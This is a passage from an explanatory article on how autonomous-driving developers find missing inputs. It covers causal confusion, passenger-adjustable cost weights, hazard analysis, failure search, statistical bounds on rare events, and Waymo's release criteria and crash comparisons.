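Self-play can leave out human habits too. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that software trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It therefore adds a reward for human-like driving, based on a model trained on recorded traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data.

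### How an extra input can mislead

Giving a learning system every available input can make it drive worse, even though a missing input can cause a crash. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows why. Suppose software learns to drive by copying a person, and its camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The software can predict braking very accurately from the light without learning to look for pedestrians. When it drives by itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. If the light had been covered during training, the software would have had to learn when to brake from the road.

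The car's own recent actions can mislead it in the same way. In a ten-minute recording sampled ten times a second, a driver might brake 20 times. A program that repeats the driver's previous action would be wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 40 of the 6,000 samples. The program would be 99.3% accurate, but a car that used it would never begin to brake.

This program would score better on ordinary accuracy tests than one that watches the road and makes a few more mistakes. A longer recording of similar driving wouldn't help, since the previous action would predict the next one just as well. The fault appears when the software's own actions affect its later inputs, as they do in closed-loop simulation. De Haan and colleagues propose training the software to drive with different subsets of its inputs, then finding out which subset contains the real causes through either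 trial drives or questions to an expert.

Past movement is sometimes a useful input, since DriveIRL's comfort score fell most when the feature for it was removed. Phan-Minh and colleagues also slightly changed the car's recorded position and speed during training so that the network would learn to recover from errors. Without these changes, the rate of tailgating rose from 1.5% to 5.5%.

### Letting passengers change the weights

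Two systems from 2026 let the passenger influence the weights while keeping some control over collision risk in the designers' hands.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a language model to translate a passenger's requests into cost weights. If the passenger says "I'm feeling dizzy", for example, the model rates six cost terms from 1 to 10 and sets a target speed. It then describes the change in plain language, and the new weights take effect only after the passenger agrees.

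When the passenger asked for normal driving, speed had a rating of 7 and collision risk 5. When the passenger said they were very late, the speed rating rose to 9 and the collision risk rating stayed at 5, so risk counted about a fifth less relative to speed. A second, very large penalty, which the passenger can't change, applies only when the collision probability is above 5%. Below that level, one person's hurry can increase the risk to other road users. In this test the effect on speed was tiny, because surrounding traffic held the car to about 3.5 m/s after either request.

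The language model can also adjust the weights based on a written description of the scene. In a simulated motorway merge, the researchers used a description in which the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate collision risk. The planner applied the resulting weights before the merge, and the car crashed. The planner was still forecasting the other vehicles' movements, but the false description had led the language model to give those forecasts too little weight. When the researchers used a more cautious description for the first part of the manoeuvre, the car merged safely.

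*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers the weights from how passengers feel during a ride. The software compares pairs of rides and treats the one with the higher average emotion score as the one the passenger prefers. For two rides, the formula is the same as in the cyclist example. The software learns weights for speed, motion sickness and acceleration, but the weight on collision risk stays fixed.

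The researchers tested it on three invented passengers, each with three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. Average emotion scores improved in seven of the nine cases. The worst failure involved Zoey, who enjoys speed until she reaches a certain level of sickness and then becomes extremely unhappy. With high susceptibility, she crossed that level in one of four test rides, and her average score fell from 0.7 to −33. The smooth weighted sum learned for her worked on most rides, but she needed a hard constraint to keep her sickness below that level.

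Adding features didn't reliably help either. The version with all three had the highest average score in only one of the nine cases, while two versions that each left out one feature came first in four cases each. This ranking is uncertain because each case had only four test rides. Acceleration also causes motion sickness, so several combinations of weights could explain the same preferences.

### What people still write in end-to-end systems

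Waymo and Tesla disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much of their driving software is still hand-written, but research on systems without separate perception and planning stages gives some idea.

*Pictura* (2026) trains driving software through self-play, using a camera-like view of the road. The software can therefore learn which parts of the scene matter without a list of features like DriveIRL's. People still chose the terms of its reward, which adds points for reaching waypoints and the goal, and subtracts them for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red and other infractions. Even if the software could see a school bus's stop arm, it wouldn't learn to wait unless passing the bus affected the reward.

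Designers could avoid writing that penalty by training the software to copy people, or by rewarding it for human-like driving as *SPACeR* does. But people also break the rules. When the Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus in January 2026, five other vehicles did too. If the recordings contain many violations like these, designers have to remove them or write a rule that overrides them.

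## How developers search for missing inputs

Designers can add a rule for stopped school buses only once they realise the software needs one. Developers can read a cost function term by term, as Knox and colleagues did with their eight checks, but they will find only the gaps they think to look for. To find others, they analyse hazards, run experiments on the software and watch what happens on the road. They can also make the problem smaller by restricting where the car drives.

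### Driving where fewer inputs matter

A car's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it is designed to handle. A car that never uses freeways doesn't need to recognise a closed freeway lane, and one that stays in Phoenix hardly needs to account for snow. In California, a company's permit depends on the ODD it has certified, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026).

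*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's account of its release process, describes the limits the company adjusts each time it approves new software. Waymo decides which new conditions to allow, such as denser fog, releases the software to the fleet in stages, caps the total mileage and divides that mileage between cities.

A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault nobody has found yet. Suppose a fault injures someone once every 10 million miles on average. If the company reviews the release after 2 million miles, there is an 18% chance that the fault has already injured someone, compared with 63% after 10 million miles.

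These limits work only if the company or the car can tell when one applies, which was the weakness of Waymo's flood restrictions. They also don't help with an input that matters on ordinary streets, where the school-bus violations happened.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software was following its design when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history. The standard divides scenarios according to whether developers know about them and whether the car would behave dangerously in them:

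| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The vehicle ahead brakes gently | A child could run out from behind a parked van |
| Unknown | The car meets a parade float for the first time and stops safely | A tow truck pulls a pickup backwards at an angle, before the Phoenix collisions |

Developers try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios and then change the car to handle them safely. The pickup became a known hazard in December 2023, and Waymo's software update was meant to make its cars handle that scenario safely.

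A safe scenario can also become hazardous. Waymo's cars had encountered school buses for years before a software release in August 2025 made the cars set off too early. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the software as well as the road, so a list of safe scenarios can go out of date when the software changes.

Developers also have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains how they choose a benchmark, such as human driving, derive a limit on harm from it and turn that limit into pass-or-fail tests. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes limits on the car's overall risk from limits for particular scenarios. A car could meet an overall limit on injuries and still exceed the limit for encounters with stopped school buses.

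### A hazard analysis of a lane change

ISO 21448 suggests using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find the circumstances that trigger dangerous behaviour (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen*, 2024). *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) says that STPA identifies more causes than traditional methods do, including many in which no component fails.

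Analysts first decide which accidents they want to prevent and map out which parts of the system control which others. They then consider how each action could be unsafe. The car might take it when it shouldn't, fail to take it when it should, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe action.

This invented analysis covers a car moving into the lane on its left:

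| Unsafe action | Information the planner needed | How it could be missing or late |
|---|---|---|
| Starts while a fast vehicle approaches from behind | That vehicle's position and speed | A lorry hides it, or the position is half a second old |
| Starts as another car enters the same gap from the far side | The other car's sideways movement or indicator | The perception system doesn't report indicators |
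| Starts into a closed lane | Cones, signs or a notice of planned roadworks | The software doesn't recognise the sign, or the map is a day old |
| Carries on after the gap has closed | The driver behind is speeding up | The forecast still assumes that he will yield |
| Stops halfway across | The new lane has no room ahead | A bend hides the queue |
| Stays behind a crashed vehicle | The vehicle isn't going to move | The software doesn't estimate how long an obstacle will stay |

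Each row can lead to a requirement. For the first row, suppose the lane change takes three seconds and the vehicle behind is closing at 10 m/s. If the designers want a gap of at least 10 m at the end, the gap at the start has to be at least 40 m. If the measurement of the other vehicle's position could be half a second old, the measured gap has to be at least 45 m, and the car needs a clear view that far back.

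The analysis doesn't show how likely the situation in each row is, and its completeness depends on who does it. The table has no row for a police officer holding traffic back by hand. An analyst might add one after hearing about Waymo's collision, but might not have thought of it before.

### Removing an input

A developer can test whether an input affects the car's decisions by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it. For example, hiding the stop lines from Sisask and colleagues' software made almost no difference, while removing time to collision from DriveIRL led to many more collisions.

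If removing an input doesn't change the car's decisions, the software may be ignoring it, or another input may be supplying the same information. For example, a car that can recognise a closed lane from either the cones or its map will still recognise it when one source is removed. Removing inputs in pairs would reveal this, but 20 inputs make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The scenarios may also never have required the input, as when developers hide stop arms in a test without school buses.

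Developers can also overestimate an input's importance if the car's decisions change when they blank it. A neural network that always received the input during training may drive strangely without it, even if it rarely needs the information.

The main limitation is that developers can't remove an input the software never had. They can instead give the planner correct information that it normally lacks, such as that a freeway lane is closed, but somebody has to think of that information first.

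### Replaying drives and searching for failures

Developers can turn a recorded drive into a new test by changing what somebody in it does. If an oncoming driver slowed in the recording, they can make him keep his speed and see whether the self-driving car still pulls out. Google ran variations like this after its car hit a bus, and Hallgarten and colleagues edited recordings to build interPlan.

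These tests have trouble representing how people react. A recorded driver who follows his original path may hit a car that he would have avoided in reality. Simulated drivers can respond, but then the result depends on the designers' assumptions about people, which may be the same mistaken assumptions built into the planner.

Developers can also test their software on reconstructions of crashes that human drivers had. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver, according to the company's safety data page, *Safety Impact*. These tests are good evidence about mistakes that people make, but weaker evidence about mistakes peculiar to software, such as hitting a telephone pole after judging it harmless, because people rarely make those.

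Developers use automated search to look for failures that nobody has recorded. With ten details to vary, such as when a pedestrian steps out and how fast the next car is going, and ten values for each, there are 10 billion combinations. At 1,000 simulations a second, testing them all would take almost four months. A search algorithm therefore uses the results so far to pick the next test. If a pedestrian who steps out at 2.0 seconds comes within a metre of the car, for example, it may try 2.1 seconds next.

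The search algorithm needs a score that ranks results by how close they are to failure, and that score can leave things out too. A search for collisions alone won't report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. It may also find crashes that depend on absurd behaviour by other drivers. Some methods favour the most likely sequences of events that end in a failure, but estimating likelihood requires another model of how people behave.

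### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car completes n trips without a particular kind of event. If the true probability of the event is p per trip, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If Waymo's cars met 6,000 stopped school buses without a violation, the upper bound would be 3/6,000, or one violation in 2,000 encounters. A fleet that met 3,000 buses a week could still have 1.5 violations a week, about as many as Austin's school district recorded. (The numbers of encounters are invented.)

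The rule assumes that the encounters are independent, that each has the same probability of going wrong, and that somebody would have noticed a violation. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the cars passed the same 50 bus stops 120 times each, and the result depends mostly on the stop's layout, they have tested only 50 layouts. For a new layout, the bound is closer to 3/50, or 6%.

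Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* applies the same rule to deaths. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without one. Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and accepts that this is too few to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

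Minor collisions are much more common than fatal ones, so developers can measure them sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles of supervised driving as enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. But a low rate doesn't rule out a fault that rarely causes minor collisions and might still kill someone.

### The chance of a new kind of surprise

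The 3/n rule applies to an event that developers have already defined. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, helps with events they haven't thought of. Suppose engineers have logged 200 surprises and sorted them into kinds, and 40 of the surprises are the only one of their kind. Then

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ 40/200 = 20%

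We can see why by removing each of the 200 surprises from the log in turn and comparing it with the other 199. Forty of them are unlike any of the others. The next surprise is in roughly the same position as a removed one, so it has about a 20% chance of being unlike anything in the log.

If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has one surprise every 100,000 miles, it will have about 40 surprises in the next week. If a fifth of those are of new kinds, that makes about eight. The number of new kinds per week should fall as the engineers log more surprises. If it doesn't, they have probably seen only a small part of what can happen.

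This estimate assumes that surprises occur independently and that future driving resembles past driving. It also depends on how the engineers sort the log. If they put a hidden officer and a missed hand signal together under "police", they have fewer kinds of surprise with only one example, and the estimate falls even though the car is no safer. The estimate doesn't measure severity, and it leaves out anything the log doesn't record, which may include a car driving smoothly into a closed lane.

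### After a software update

Both calculations assume that the next trip will be like the previous ones. An update makes that less likely, because it can change how the car behaves in a situation it used to handle well, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses.

Most of the software may be unchanged after an update, so discarding all earlier test data would be too strict. Favarò and colleagues combine tests of the new version with data from earlier versions that remain relevant to its behaviour. Judging which data remain relevant is difficult when a change to prediction can affect the planner's choices.

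The latest software version rarely drives enough miles on its own to support a firm conclusion about serious crashes. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, according to Waymo (2026). At that rate, a release that stays on the road for six weeks covers about 24 million miles. Waymo averages about 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, so the expected number over those six weeks is about 0.24. If the release were five times as dangerous, the expected number would be about 1.2, and there would still be a 30% chance of no such crashes.

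### Waymo's release criteria

Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether new software is ready. Several correspond to the methods above:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses of the car, its behaviour and its operation |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
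| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions, compared with human crash rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Rates of violations in selected situations |
| High severity | Coverage of dangerous scenarios, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field safety | New sources of risk that appear after release |

The remaining five are cybersecurity, verification of requirements, interactions with vulnerable road users such as cyclists, the worst plausible result of each software bug, and management of known risks. The high-severity criterion comes closest to the Good–Turing estimate, because a high rate of discovery suggests that many dangerous scenarios remain unknown. Waymo doesn't say whether it uses that formula.

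A committee of senior managers reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has been enough to block a release. Waymo doesn't publish its targets, so outsiders can't tell how many school-bus violations, for instance, would stop a release.

Waymo also compares releases using "hillclimbing" metrics, which show whether the software is improving as intended. Favarò and colleagues say that they don't mean these as a cost function to optimise. But if engineers repeatedly choose the version with better metrics, anything the metrics leave out can get worse, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The twelve criteria require several kinds of evidence, which helps if at least one kind covers what the metrics miss.

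### A good average with a gap in it

Waymo published its latest crash comparison on 24 September 2026. It covers driving through June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its figures for human drivers come from police reports and exclude freeways.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
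| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and a later one covered 56.7 million. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar difference in injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

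The average doesn't show how results differ by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These counts include crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo car.

Small numbers can also make results in one city look better than the evidence supports. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles. At the human crash rate there, it would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

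Even a precise average barely reflects what happens in rare situations. Waymo reported that its cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times in 2026, without injuring anyone. If all 24 entries had injured someone and been included in the comparison, Waymo's total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 207, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 80%. Few readers would notice that change, even though road workers would have had good reason to object to the cars.

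The comparison couldn't have detected this problem. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has too few miles there, and it counts crashes, not violations, so the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the school-bus fault didn't affect the crash rate. Waymo's record is compatible with California's freeway ban because the cars can be much safer than human drivers on most trips and still lack something they need near roadworks.

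### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, ran its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. It then excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car under manual control, and two with no usable description. That left 736 crashes involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies.

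Companies had to report even minor contact, but people often don't report a scrape. So the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors because it would make a small bump look serious. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and they discussed the rest. Only 22% of the crashes met the standard.

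Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, and the cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Waymo's results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, although the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues also counted crashes without injuries and used human crash rates for the whole urban area. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most, and busy districts tend to have more crashes. The IIHS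 method may therefore understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, while Waymo's method depends on the company weighting locations correctly.

The study supports Waymo's main claim, but it isn't fully independent because Waymo supplied the mileage data. No other company publishes enough mileage data for a similar comparison. The researchers warn that they can't keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

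Critics also question the comparison group. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Koopman points out that new cars are much safer than the 12-year-old vehicles typical of US roads. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change road safety today, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. The insurance comparison partly answers Koopman's point about newer cars. Quartz (2026) reports another reservation, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so their record may not carry over to other roads.

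### Monitoring after release

Monitoring cars in real traffic can reveal inputs that designers didn't think to test. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, Waymo's field monitoring found the first school-bus violation linked to the August 2025 release, even though that car received no citation.

A rise in violations after an update, like the one that led Waymo's engineers to the cause, is relatively easy to spot. A fault that has existed since the service began causes no such rise, so engineers have to recognise that the usual rate is too high.

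Releasing software in stages exposes fewer people to a fault, but it also slows discovery. Suppose a fault causes one violation every 500,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about eight violations in the first week. If only 5% of the cars had the new software, they would drive 400,000 miles in two weeks, with a 45% chance of no violations. In that case, a company that then installed the software everywhere would do so without having found the fault, even if its monitoring detected every violation.

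Monitoring systems can miss violations, because software that doesn't identify a closure may not report that the car has entered one. A company therefore also needs information from outside the car, such as police reports, passenger complaints, school-bus camera footage and notices of planned roadworks. Federal crash reports don't fill this gap, because they don't cover violations that involve no crash, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anything.
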